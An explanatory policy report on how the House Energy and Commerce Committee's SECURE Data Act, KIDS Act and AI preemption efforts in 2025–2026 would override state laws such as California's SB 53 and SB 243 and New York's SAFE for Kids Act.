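# House Energy and Commerce Republicans' plans on AI preemption, federal privacy law and children's online safety

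## The committee, the state laws and how federal law overrides them

In the US House of Representatives, the Committee on Energy and Commerce writes most federal law on consumer protection and communications. In 2025 and 2026 its Republican majority worked on legislation covering consumer privacy, children's online safety and artificial intelligence (AI). The main bills are the SECURE Data Act, a privacy bill that Rep. John Joyce introduced in April 2026; the KIDS Act, a children's safety package that passed the House in June 2026; and the Great American AI Act, which Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published that month as a discussion draft, a text released for comment before formal introduction.

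Each bill has a preemption clause, which makes federal law override state law. States have written much of the American law on these subjects, so much of each bill's effect depends on that clause. The subjects also overlap. A social media feed, for example, uses personal data, has children among its users and counts as an AI system under many legal definitions. A preemption clause in a privacy bill can therefore override a state's AI rules, whether or not anyone intended it to.

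### The committee and three of its members

The House Energy and Commerce Committee deals with privacy, children's apps and AI products as business practices that affect consumers. Its *A Resolution* (2025), which divided the work among subcommittees, gave consumer privacy, consumer protection and the Federal Trade Commission (the main federal consumer protection agency) to the subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade. The subcommittee on Communications and Technology got the liability of internet services and "technology generally". The resolution doesn't mention AI, so AI has to fall under these broader headings.

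The *Authorization and Oversight Plan of the Committee on Energy and Commerce* for 2025 and 2026 lists data privacy, AI applications and children's dependence on social media under one heading, consumer privacy and data security. The House Energy and Commerce Committee reported that, at a single session in 2026, its commerce subcommittee forwarded both an open-source AI bill and a bill on teenagers' exposure to social media.

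Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, became chairman of the full committee in January 2025, according to the Benton Institute's *New Leadership for House Commerce Committee in the 119th Congress* (2025). The chairman largely decides which bills get a hearing and a vote. Joyce, a physician from Pennsylvania, leads the privacy work. Obernolte, a Californian who founded a video game company and has a graduate degree in AI, leads the AI work. He and the Democrat Ted Lieu led a bipartisan House task force on AI in 2024.

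### Four state laws

Four state laws, placed at different points between AI, privacy and child protection, make good tests of what a preemption clause would displace.

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest of them to publish their safety frameworks.
- California's automated decision-making regulations, which the state's privacy agency voted to adopt in July 2025, require businesses that use such technology for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, to tell people beforehand and in most cases let them opt out, with compliance due from January 2027.
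- California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know to be minors, every three hours, that they are talking to a machine.
- New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, forbids social media platforms to give users under 18 an algorithmic feed based on their data without a parent's consent, starting 180 days after the state attorney general issues final rules.

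Only SB 53 clearly falls under a single subject. The automated decision-making regulations are based on a privacy statute but mostly govern AI. New York restricts an algorithm by limiting the data it can use. SB 243 is an AI law with extra duties toward children.

### Express and implied preemption

Congress can displace these laws because the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025) describes two ways federal law can displace, or preempt, state law. Preemption is express when the federal statute explicitly displaces state law, and implied when courts infer it from the statute's structure and purpose.

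Implied preemption can occur when Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left the states no room, as with nuclear safety. More often, the argument is that the federal and state laws conflict. If Congress forbade AI developers to disclose safety incidents to anyone but a federal agency, a developer could not obey both that rule and SB 53, so the state's reporting duty would be preempted even if the federal act did not mention preemption. A state law is also preempted if it obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Courts require an actual conflict for this, rather than a hypothetical one.

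An express preemption clause can set a floor, which is a federal minimum that leaves states free to pass stricter laws, or a ceiling, which is a standard they may not exceed. Most federal privacy statutes set floors. The health privacy law HIPAA, for example, leaves in place any state privacy rule that is "more stringent". Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told the committee that ceilings are "an aberration" in this area of law. That holds for most federal privacy laws, but *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald* (Fitzgerald, 2026) also classes the Fair Credit Reporting Act as a floor, which understates how far that act overrides state law. The Congressional Research Service describes a 1996 amendment to it as a strong preemption provision, meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

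Even when a federal law sets only a minimum standard, there can be disputes about which state laws it overrides. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 displaces only state laws "inconsistent" with it, and gives individuals no right to sue. The federal appeals court for the western states has let families sue under state law over conduct that the federal act also forbids. Some trial courts elsewhere have ruled that such lawsuits are inconsistent with the act.

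### "Relates to" and narrower wordings

The Supreme Court often presumes that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers, but it has declined to apply that presumption to express preemption clauses. How far such a clause overrides state law therefore depends heavily on its wording.

The broadest common preemption clauses override state laws that "relate to" the subject of the federal act. The Supreme Court has called such clauses "deliberately expansive". They override a state law that has a connection with the federal subject or merely refers to it, unless its effect on that subject is "tenuous, remote, or peripheral".

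The phrase "with respect to" sharply narrows the clause. A federal trucking statute preempted state laws related to the prices, routes and services of motor carriers "with respect to the transportation of property". In *Dan's City Used Cars v. Pelkey* (2013), the Court held that the statute did not preempt New Hampshire's rules on storing and disposing of towed cars because they did not concern transportation. Appeals courts have applied this reading to privacy law. One upheld a Nevada rule that makes debt collectors wait sixty days before reporting medical debt, because federal credit reporting law regulates the accuracy of such reports, not when they must be made.

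Another narrower option is to preempt what the federal law "covers". In *CSX Transportation v. Easterwood* (1993), a widow sued a railroad over her husband's death at a crossing. The Court held that federal rules cover a subject only if they "substantially subsume" it. Under that test, federal speed limits blocked her claim that the train was going too fast, but a federal manual on the size and shape of warning signs did not block her claim that the crossing had inadequate warnings.

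Suppose a federal privacy act lets people opt out of targeted advertising but has no provision on social media feeds. Under a "covered by" clause, New York could argue that the act does not substantially subsume the subject of feeds for minors. Under a "relates to" clause, a platform would only need to show a real connection between the New York law and the federal act. Both restrict what companies do with personal data, so the platform would have a much stronger argument than New York.

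Congress can also add a savings clause, which lists state laws that survive. Two earlier privacy bills from the committee, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 and the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, combined "covered by" wording with long lists of such laws. Federal law can still override what a savings clause covers. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court held that a savings clause took a lawsuit over a missing airbag outside the express preemption clause, but that federal law displaced the suit because the suit conflicted with federal objectives.

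### The 2025 moratorium

The committee first tried to preempt state AI laws in the large tax and spending bill of 2025. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025) would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It set no federal standard to replace the state laws.

The definitions were broad. An automated decision system was any process derived from machine learning, statistics or data analytics that issued a "score, classification, or recommendation" to influence or replace a human decision. The exceptions protected laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like other technology doing a comparable job.

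The ban clearly covered California's automated decision-making regulations. It would also have stopped California from enforcing SB 53 and SB 243, which were not yet law, until 2035. Whether it covered the SAFE for Kids Act was arguable. A feed does produce recommendations, but courts could have taken years to settle whether it "materially" influences a decision.

Before the floor vote, concern for children's safety led Republicans to exempt state laws that carry criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the revisions mattered for enforcing laws against child sexual abuse material. The exemption did not cover civil laws such as SB 243. At a subcommittee hearing the day before the vote, speakers repeatedly raised the dangers of chatbots for children and the case of a 14-year-old boy in Florida who had killed himself after conversations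 with a Character.AI chatbot. Obernolte argued that states had grown attached to their own privacy laws and resisted a federal one, and that a moratorium would keep the same thing from happening with AI. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 to 214.

The Senate could not keep the ban as written because the bill was moving under budget reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the filibuster but excludes provisions that are not mainly about money. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a funding condition. His June 5 text withheld broadband money from states that wanted to regulate AI (Axios, 2025). The Senate parliamentarian later allowed the condition only on a new $500 million fund, not on the existing $42 billion broadband program, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

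Both sides then argued about which children's and privacy laws would survive. Cruz's majority on the Senate Commerce Committee maintained in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* that "tech-neutral" state laws on privacy and child online safety were safe. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that many such laws are not neutral. Her *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* listed 17 states whose privacy laws let people opt out of automated profiling. She expected those laws to survive but lose the provisions that apply to AI. Her reading of the text was right, at least for rules that single out automated processing.

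Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that Cruz's language would undermine state laws on children's safety and privacy. According to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington & Burling, the two senators agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt certain state laws, including those on child online safety. The exemption protected these laws only where they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". In a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Ranking Member Cantwell predicted that social media companies would call every restriction on their algorithms an undue burden. A state would have had to win that argument before it could rely on the exemption.

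The deal collapsed during the final round of voting. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to adopt Blackburn's amendment striking the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. Cruz voted for the amendment too, so not all 99 senators were rejecting preemption on principle.

Children's safety and privacy were a large part of why the moratorium failed, but not the only reason. In May, Blackburn's main example had been Tennessee's protection of musicians against AI imitations of their voices, and 17 Republican governors had also opposed the moratorium. On the day of the vote, she said states must stay free to act until Congress passes preemptive laws "like the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill*, 2025). She meant the Senate version of the Kids Online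 Safety Act (KOSA), which she sponsors. She wanted Congress to settle children's safety and privacy before AI preemption. Guthrie promised to keep trying: "We're still gonna work it."

### The defense bill and the executive order

The next attempt came in November 2025, when Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republicans were looking at adding AI preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. President Trump backed the idea on social media, calling for a single federal standard, in the defense bill or on its own. He wrote that this could be done in a way that protects children, but he named no children's law that the standard would exempt or that Congress would pass alongside it. Scalise gave up on adding preemption to the defense bill in early December, and the bill became law without it.

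Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on December 11. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so Trump used it to direct federal agencies to put pressure on the states. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and deny some remaining broadband money to the states that had them. He also told two advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws.

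In the last of these steps, the order barred the advisers from proposing to preempt state child safety laws. It put no such limit on the task force or the broadband money. The exemption arguably covered SB 243 and the SAFE for Kids Act, but it did not cover SB 53 or the automated decision-making regulations.

The order also did not come with a children's bill. Blackburn supplied one on March 18, 2026, in a discussion draft that based its children's provisions on KOSA. The draft also sought to deliver the preemption the White House wanted, according to the IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*.

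## The privacy bill: from working group to the SECURE Data Act

While attempts to block state AI laws outright were failing, another group of committee Republicans was writing a privacy bill that would override some of the same laws.

### The working group

On February 12, 2025, Guthrie and Joyce announced a privacy working group of nine Republicans, led by Joyce. Mondaq's *New Data Privacy Working Group Created by US House Committee* lists the other members as Morgan Griffith, Troy Balderson, Obernolte, Russell Fry, Nick Langworthy, Tom Kean, Craig Goldman and Julie Fedorchak.

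Guthrie wanted a fresh start. According to the Free State Foundation's *House Commerce Leaders Create Privacy Working Group* (2025), the committee's previous attempt, the bipartisan American Privacy Rights Act, stalled in June 2024 when, at the last minute, the committee cancelled a session to amend and vote on it. The liberal Center for American Progress' *Response to the House Energy & Commerce Privacy Working Group* (2025) objected that a group without Democrats broke sharply with the committee's earlier bipartisan work.

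Nine days after the announcement, the group sought public advice through the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Privacy Working Group Request For Information* (2025). The request asked what "degree of preemption" a federal law should adopt, which assumed there would be some. A separate section on AI observed that most state privacy laws already regulate AI through rules on automated decisions, and that more states were passing laws specifically on AI. It then asked how a federal privacy law should "account for state-level AI frameworks, including requirements related to automated decision-making". The group suggested no answer, but it plainly knew that a privacy bill could affect state AI rules.

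The working group received over 250 written responses and met with over 170 organizations, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committees on Energy and Commerce and Financial Services Introduce Pair of Privacy Bills*. Joyce introduced the resulting bill, H.R. 8413, on April 21, 2026, with the group's other eight members as cosponsors.

### What the bill requires

The *SECURE Data Act*, a 2026 U.S. House bill, would apply to companies that handle the personal data of more than 200,000 people a year and have at least $25 million in annual revenue. It would also apply to companies that handle data on 100,000 people and earn at least a quarter of their revenue from selling it. These thresholds are higher than in any state privacy law. But the bill counts people nationwide, so a company operating in many states may reach the federal threshold more easily, according to *Contextualizing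 the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape*, a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

The SECURE Data Act exempts nonprofits, universities, governments, health providers covered by HIPAA and most financial institutions. It also exempts data about employees and job applicants. A companion bill from the House Financial Services Committee covers financial data.

The bill would let people see, correct and delete the data a company holds on them, and get a copy to take elsewhere. They could also opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data and certain automated decisions. The opt-out from automated decisions is the closest the bill comes to regulating AI. It covers only decisions to deny someone healthcare, a rental home or a job, and only when no human reviews or takes any part in the decision. A landlord who had an employee glance at each rejection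 could argue that the right did not apply.

The right to opt out of hiring decisions may give job applicants almost no protection. The bill's definition of a consumer excludes anyone acting in an employment context, and the bill also exempts job applicants' data.

Under the bill, companies could collect only data that is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes they disclose. Fitzgerald told the committee that this rewards companies for listing every purpose they can think of in their privacy policies. She cited Connecticut's attorney general, who enforces a similar rule and has called it an "exploitable standard". Maryland instead limits collection to what a company needs to provide the product a customer asked for. An app could collect data to train an AI model under the federal rule if its privacy policy listed training as a purpose, but in Maryland the company would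 have to show that it needed the data to provide the product.

Companies would need consent to process sensitive data, such as health diagnoses and precise location. The bill treats all data collected from teenagers aged 13 to 15 as sensitive and requires a parent's consent to process it. Only a parent could ask a company to delete it. State laws typically leave such choices to the teenagers, FPF noted, and usually apply only when a company knows a user's age or deliberately ignores it. The bill has no such condition. Fitzgerald predicted that parents would face so many consent requests that they would stop reading them.

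Data brokers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, which would publish a searchable list with links to each broker's instructions for exercising privacy rights. California already goes further by letting people send one deletion request to all registered brokers. The bill's definition of a data broker would exclude many sellers of data, since it covers only companies that get at least half their revenue from selling data on people who are not their customers or users.

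The commission and state attorneys general would enforce the act. Before suing, they would have to give a company written notice and 45 days to fix the problem. If the company fixed it and promised in writing not to do it again, the law would treat the violation as never having happened. Fitzgerald cited Texas's lawsuit against the insurer Allstate for secretly collecting and selling location data. She argued that under the bill, a company that did this could escape any penalty by stopping within 45 days. Many states have made such grace periods optional or let them expire.

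The bill has no private right of action, so individuals could not sue companies directly for breaking it. According to Zweifel-Keegan and Botero's review for the IAPP, *SECURE Data Act*, the bill's drafters point out that the standard state model does not let individuals sue either.

### Section 15 and the four state laws

Section 15, a single sentence, forbids states from keeping or enforcing any law that "relates to the provisions of this Act". The bill has no savings clause to protect particular state laws. *The SECURE Data Act*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes this as a ceiling.

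Even under this broad wording, a state law must have a real connection with something in the act. Of the four test laws, California's automated decision-making regulations are the most exposed to preemption, because the bill has its own rules on notice and opting out. If they were preempted, Californians would have only the narrower federal right to opt out, which does not cover lending, for example, as California's rules do.

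The outcome for hiring is less certain. FPF believes state laws that cover data exempt from the bill, such as employee data, may be hard to preempt fully. California could argue that its rules on hiring software do not relate to a bill that leaves out job applicants' data. An employer could reply that the exemption is one of the bill's provisions, and that the bill's definition of a significant decision expressly includes denying someone a job.

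New York's SAFE for Kids Act would probably be preempted too. It requires companies to get a parent's consent to use young teenagers' data for algorithmic feeds, and the bill requires a parent's consent to use that data for almost any purpose. The New York law works by restricting the use of data, though the state could argue that it is about addictive design rather than privacy. If the law were preempted, 16- and 17-year-olds would lose the most, because the bill treats them as adults.

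SB 243 has a better chance of surviving. The SECURE Data Act has no rules on how chatbots respond to suicidal users or what they tell minors. An operator could argue that SB 243's reminders for minors relate to the federal bill's provisions on teenagers, but those provisions concern only personal data. SB 53 looks safest because the federal bill doesn't address the safety of AI models. Section 15 therefore mainly threatens state AI rules that control personal data or regulate automated decisions about individuals.

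### EPIC's list

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which opposes the bill, expects section 15 to displace far more. An appendix to Fitzgerald's testimony lists state laws that EPIC believes would fall, including:

- comprehensive privacy laws in 22 states;
- Colorado's AI Act and California's automated decision-making regulations;
- the SAFE for Kids Act, children's design codes in five states and app store laws in four;
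- age checks for pornography and similar material in 25 states;
- Illinois's biometric privacy law and Washington's health data law;
- data breach notification laws, and bans on sharing intimate images without consent, in all 50 states.

EPIC describes the list as incomplete, but SB 53 and SB 243 are not on it.

Less partisan analysts agree with much of this. FPF thinks the clause could preempt the comprehensive privacy laws, children's privacy laws, data broker laws and the Illinois and Washington statutes. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero are more cautious, expecting the comprehensive laws and broker registries to be preempted, and "possibly" some laws on particular sectors. Like California's regulations, Colorado's AI Act is at risk because it covers AI used in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing.

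The preemption argument is much weaker for the listed laws on intimate images and pornography, because the bill has no provisions on either subject. A defendant would have to argue that almost any law involving personal information relates to the act, and a remote connection is not enough for preemption.

It is less clear whether the bill would override state breach-notification laws. The bill requires companies to keep data secure but not to tell people about a breach. A court could find the two subjects related and rule that the bill overrides state notification duties, with no federal duty to replace them. But the bill also requires data brokers, when they register, to describe any security incident they have reported to a "Federal or State governmental entity" under an applicable law, which suggests the drafters expected state reporting laws to survive. Lawsuits over breaches may be more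 vulnerable. The bill may override many state-law claims by victims, according to Paul, Weiss, and it would give them no new right to sue.

Courts would have to settle much of this. FPF pointed out that preemption would not be automatic, since someone would have to challenge each state law. Fitzgerald expects companies to argue preemption in lawsuits over harm to children. In May 2026 Meta, Snap, YouTube and TikTok agreed to pay $27 million to settle a Kentucky school district's suit over addictive design. Many of the district's claims relied on personalized feeds, and she thinks defendants in similar cases would argue that section 15 bars such claims.

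### The June 2026 hearing

The commerce subcommittee held a hearing on the bill on June 3. According to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), the witnesses were Fitzgerald; Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group; Ashli Watts, who heads the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce; and Tyler Bridegan, a former privacy enforcement official in Texas.

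Supporters argued that 22 different state laws are too many for companies that operate nationwide. Watts said small businesses were struggling with the differences, and Goodloe said companies should protect people's data "no matter where they live", according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Guthrie said, "We're competing with China to innovate."

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* called for strong preemption to end a "growing patchwork". It also praised the bill for building on an approach that more than 2,500 state lawmakers of both parties have supported. These arguments are in tension because the more the state laws agree, the less a company saves by replacing them. A favorable analysis from the libertarian Reason Foundation, *The SECURE Data Act could reduce compliance costs and improve consistency*,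 describes the bill as close to a model that businesses have been building toward for several years, except in California. Much of the benefit to companies may therefore come from overriding California and the few other states with stricter rules.

Fitzgerald said the state laws resemble each other because technology companies lobbied for the same weak model. She quoted Whitney Westerfield, a Republican state senator in Kentucky who had proposed a stronger privacy bill. Westerfield blamed opposition from the state's chamber of commerce, whose president, Watts, was sitting next to Fitzgerald. Westerfield said the chamber had taken its information from some of the largest companies in the country.

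Fitzgerald also told the committee that the bill was weaker than the weakest state law, which is an overstatement. The bill has a data minimization rule that Iowa's and Utah's laws lack, and FPF found it closest to the narrower state laws, such as those of Kentucky and Tennessee. Her specific comparisons are more persuasive. Twelve states make companies honor a browser setting that opts people out of targeted advertising and data sales on every site they visit, while the bill would only have the Commerce Department study the idea for up to three years. Nineteen of the 22 state laws require companies to assess the risks of some kinds of data processing, but the bill does not.

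Hawaii's Office of Consumer Protection opposed the bill that month. Officials said in Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026) that a federal ceiling would keep the state's legislature from responding to new technologies that affect privacy. Hawaii is not one of the 22 states with a comprehensive privacy law, so its objection was mainly about losing the power to write one.

### The earlier bills and the bill's prospects

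Eric Null (2026), in *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises*, called the bill a major step back from earlier federal proposals. In 2022 the committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act 53 to 2. That bill also preempted state laws, but more narrowly, and Democrats and privacy groups got a lot in return. It limited data collection more strictly, and Maryland later based its own limit on that provision. It also let individuals sue for actual damages and for court orders to stop violations. The 2024 bill also included a right to sue.

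Fitzgerald said EPIC supported both bills despite their preemption clauses because it considered their rules largely stronger than state law. The SECURE Data Act preempts more state law and drops the right to sue.

The bipartisan approach had not produced a law either. The 2022 bill never got a vote on the House floor, and the 2024 bill did not get through the full committee. Guthrie said he wanted a bill "that can get across the finish line", according to Crowell & Moring's *House Committee Seeks Comment on New Comprehensive Data Privacy and Security Framework* (2025).

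The SECURE Data Act has made less progress than the 2022 bill. LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) lists 11 sponsors, all Republicans, whereas Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, introduced the 2022 bill. By the end of August, the House had referred the 2026 bill to the Energy and Commerce and Judiciary committees but taken no further action. Quinlan (2026) reported in September, in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, that experts thought a federal privacy law was highly unlikely to pass that year.

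The bill was apparently still in committee in early December, and it will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The KIDS Act, which has its own privacy and data broker provisions, had already passed the House.

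## The children's safety package and its changing preemption clause

The KIDS Act passed the House with Democratic votes after Republicans gave up most of the preemption they had first proposed. Its best-known component is the House version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). As written in December 2025, that bill would have overridden any state law related to it. By June 2026, the package would override only state laws that conflicted with it and would let states protect minors more strictly.

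### The December 2025 package

The commerce subcommittee, chaired by the Florida Republican Gus Bilirakis, considered 19 measures at a hearing on children's online safety on December 2, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Offers Pared-Back Kids Online Safety Bill* (2025). The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairmen Guthrie and Bilirakis Announce CMT Subcommittee Markup of Online Safety Bills* (2025) listed 18 for the session to amend and vote on them. On December 11 the subcommittee sent all 18 to the full committee, according to Tech Policy Press's *House Subcommittee Advances 18 Child Online Safety Bills*. Some only ordered studies or education campaigns. The two most important were House KOSA, which Bilirakis sponsored, and COPPA 2.0, an update of the 1998 children's privacy act.

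The central provision of Senate KOSA, Blackburn's bill, is a duty of care. Whenever platforms design or introduce a feature, they would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent listed harms to minors, including eating disorders, depression, anxiety and compulsive use. The Senate passed an earlier version 91 to 3 in 2024.

House KOSA dropped the duty of care, although the committee had approved a version with one in the previous Congress. Mollenkamp reports in *House panel advances kids online safety bills* that the bill instead required platforms to adopt policies against a shorter list of harms. The list included sexual exploitation, drug sales and gambling, but not eating disorders.

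The bill would also have barred states from making or enforcing laws that "relate to this Act", according to a summary by the website PolicyRisk. The SECURE Data Act uses the same broad wording. The clause would probably have preempted New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which regulates the same platforms to protect the same users. A state law imposing a duty of care on social media, which the bill itself did not impose, would have been at least as likely to be preempted.

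California's SB 243 was safer from preemption because House KOSA regulated social media platforms, not companion chatbots. An operator would have had a plausible argument for preemption only if its chatbot was part of a social media platform.

Jan Schakowsky of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, wanted a comprehensive privacy law first. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, Schakowsky (2025) said that until one passed, blocking states from protecting children was "a shameless handout to corporations and billionaires". The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an advocacy group that works with bereaved parents, objected to the same clause. Its *House Guts KOSA of Key Protections & Adds Preemption Clause* called the bill a slap in the face to grieving parents.

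Bilirakis answered that critics should judge the package as a whole, telling The Washington Times (2025) that the bills "complement and reinforce one another". In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairmen Guthrie and Bilirakis Announce Legislative Hearing on Protections for Children* (2025), he and Guthrie said they also wanted protections that could "stand the test of time". A shorter list of harms gives courts less reason to strike down a law on free speech grounds. This supports leaving out the duty of care, but it doesn't explain why states should lose their own laws.

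### The March 2026 version

On March 5, 2026, the full committee approved the KIDS Act, which merged 12 of the measures. Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* reports that the vote was 28 to 24, with every Democrat opposed. Guthrie said the lack of bipartisan agreement "cannot be an excuse for inaction". Pallone said the bills would make children less safe.

The committee put off COPPA 2.0. The Senate had just passed its own version, and Guthrie said talks with Democrats were making progress. One difference between the two bills was how much a company must know about a user's age before the law applies. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026) explains that the Senate bill covered knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". The House bill held small companies responsible only for what they actually knew. It held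 large companies responsible for information they willfully disregarded as well.

The text that Guthrie brought to the March session, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7757* (2026), had a separate preemption clause for each main subject:

- The KOSA and chatbot parts would override a state law if it "conflicts with" the federal provisions.
- The messaging part would override any state law that "regulates parental direct messaging controls" for teenagers, or that directly bans direct or disappearing messages for children under 13.
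- The gaming part would override any state law that "regulates the provision of a covered communication tool or other safeguard".
- The market research part would override any state law that regulates platforms' research on minors.
- The pornography part would override state laws to the extent that they require age checks on the sites it covers.

The bill set a ceiling on state rules for messaging, gaming, market research and pornography. A state could not require stronger parental controls on messages, for example, even if a platform could easily comply with both laws. All the preemption clauses left in place contract and tort law, product liability, criminal penalties and general consumer protection law.

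The KOSA and chatbot clauses were much narrower than December's. SB 243 would probably have survived, because an operator could follow both it and the federal chatbot rules. New York's law would probably have survived too. The federal bill required platforms to let minors opt out of personalized recommendations and to make the most protective setting the default. A platform could do both and also ask for a parent's consent, as New York requires.

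Neither law was entirely safe from preemption, because a state law can also conflict with a federal one by obstructing its purpose. A platform might have argued that Congress had deliberately left the choice of feed to teenagers, subject to parental controls. The bill also stated that its main provision on harms did not "impose a duty of care", which a company could have cited against a state law that did. That argument would have been weak, since declining to impose a duty does not forbid states from imposing one, but states would have had to answer it in court.

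This version drew broad opposition. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, called it a veiled way to "gut stronger state policies" in *Oppose H.R. 7757* (2026). State attorneys general (2026) wrote to House leaders in May that it would "insulate Big Tech from appropriate oversight and accountability". Their letter had 44 signatories from both parties, according to NCOSE's *House Should Reject KIDS Act That Benefits Big Tech, Not Kids* (2026). NCOSE also predicted that the bill would eliminate strong state protections, which was fair for the messaging and gaming clauses but overstated for KOSA and chatbots.

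### The Guthrie–Pallone deal

Guthrie and Pallone announced an agreement on June 22. Their text replaced the separate clauses with a single preemption clause, section 704 (Congressional Record, 2026). The KIDS Act would preempt a state law "only to the extent that such law, rule, requirement, or regulation conflicts" with it. Only the conflicting provision would be preempted, whereas under the March wording a company could have argued that one such provision preempted the whole state law.

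Section 704 then makes two exceptions. The act would not preempt state contract, tort or product liability law, and states could still enact or enforce any law that "provides greater protection to minors" than the act does. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) describes the result as a federal floor. It gives the example of a state law that barred gaming platforms from limiting any user's spending, which the KIDS Act would probably preempt because it requires platforms to offer such limits for minors. A state law giving parents more controls than the act requires might be enforceable.

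The deal also brought back COPPA 2.0. The original COPPA, passed in 1998, requires a parent's consent before a company collects data from a child under 13. The new version would raise that age to 14 and let teenagers aged 14 to 17 give or refuse consent themselves. It would also ban advertising targeted at individual children or teenagers, and would generally let companies collect only the data they need for the service a minor is using. Another of the committee's bills, the SECURE Data Act, would instead require a parent's consent for 14- and 15-year-olds.

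COPPA 2.0 would replace the 1998 act's rule against "inconsistent" state laws with the same preemption clause and exceptions as the rest of the package. Some courts have rejected families' lawsuits under the 1998 rule, and the exception for tort claims would make that much harder.

Data brokers that sell minors' information would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could charge them at least $22,500 a year and would publish a searchable list. They would still have to register with any state that requires it. The SECURE Data Act, by contrast, would probably end the state registries.

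Some of the federal rules became stricter. Most of the package would now apply when a company "should have known" that a user was a minor, meaning that a reasonably diligent company would have found out. The March version required actual knowledge or willful disregard. The negotiators also removed a provision that let platforms consider technical feasibility in their policies on harms, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

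The messaging rules became looser. The March bill banned disappearing messages for all minors and direct messages for children under 13. The June bill instead required controls that parents and teenagers could use to restrict both. Unlike the March bill, it allowed states to adopt the stricter bans.

The House passed the bill on June 29 by 267 to 117. House leaders used a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, so the bill got only 11 more votes than it needed.

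### The chatbot provisions and the state laws

The chatbot part of the KIDS Act would protect users under 17 when the provider knows, or should know, their age. A chatbot could not falsely tell them it was a licensed professional. It would have to disclose that it was an AI system at the start of the first conversation and whenever a young user asked. If the user brought up suicide, it would have to provide crisis hotline details. Providers would also need policies that make the chatbot suggest a break after three hours of continuous use and that address sexual exploitation and the promotion of gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol.

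These rules overlap with SB 243 but are weaker in places. California requires a protocol for any user who expresses suicidal thoughts, while the federal rule covers only minors. SB 243 also requires a reminder every three hours that the user is talking to a machine. The federal bill requires advice to take a break after three hours, but no repeated disclosure. An operator could comply with both laws, and California's extra duties give minors greater protection, so SB 243 would almost certainly survive preemption.

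New York's law should survive for the same reason. It requires a parent's consent for an algorithmic feed based on a minor's data, and it covers 17-year-olds, whom KOSA treats as adults. A platform challenging the law would first have to show that it conflicts with KOSA. The platform might then dispute that the law gives "greater protection", since working out who is under 18 may mean collecting more data from everyone. Parker Poe's *How the KIDS Act Debate Signals Where Privacy Law Is Heading* (2026) concludes that California's and New York's existing children's privacy rules would stay in effect.

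The exception applies only to the KIDS Act because it provides that "nothing in this Act" would preempt a more protective state law. If Congress also passed the SECURE Data Act, that bill's much broader preemption clause could still override the New York law.

The other two test laws were never at much risk from the children's package, because SB 53 is about the safety of the most powerful AI models and California's automated decision-making regulations are mainly about decisions such as hiring and lending. The June deal also left out any general preemption of state AI laws, a major priority for Silicon Valley according to Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval*.

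Companies therefore gained little uniformity. Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, warned clients not to assume the bill would create a single national standard. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the clause "appropriately narrow", according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms*.

### The missing duty of care

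The new clause did not satisfy the senators behind Senate KOSA. Blackburn said that without a duty of care, technology companies would keep "putting profit before the safety of our children", according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). Her Democratic cosponsor, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, wanted the House to stop the bill.

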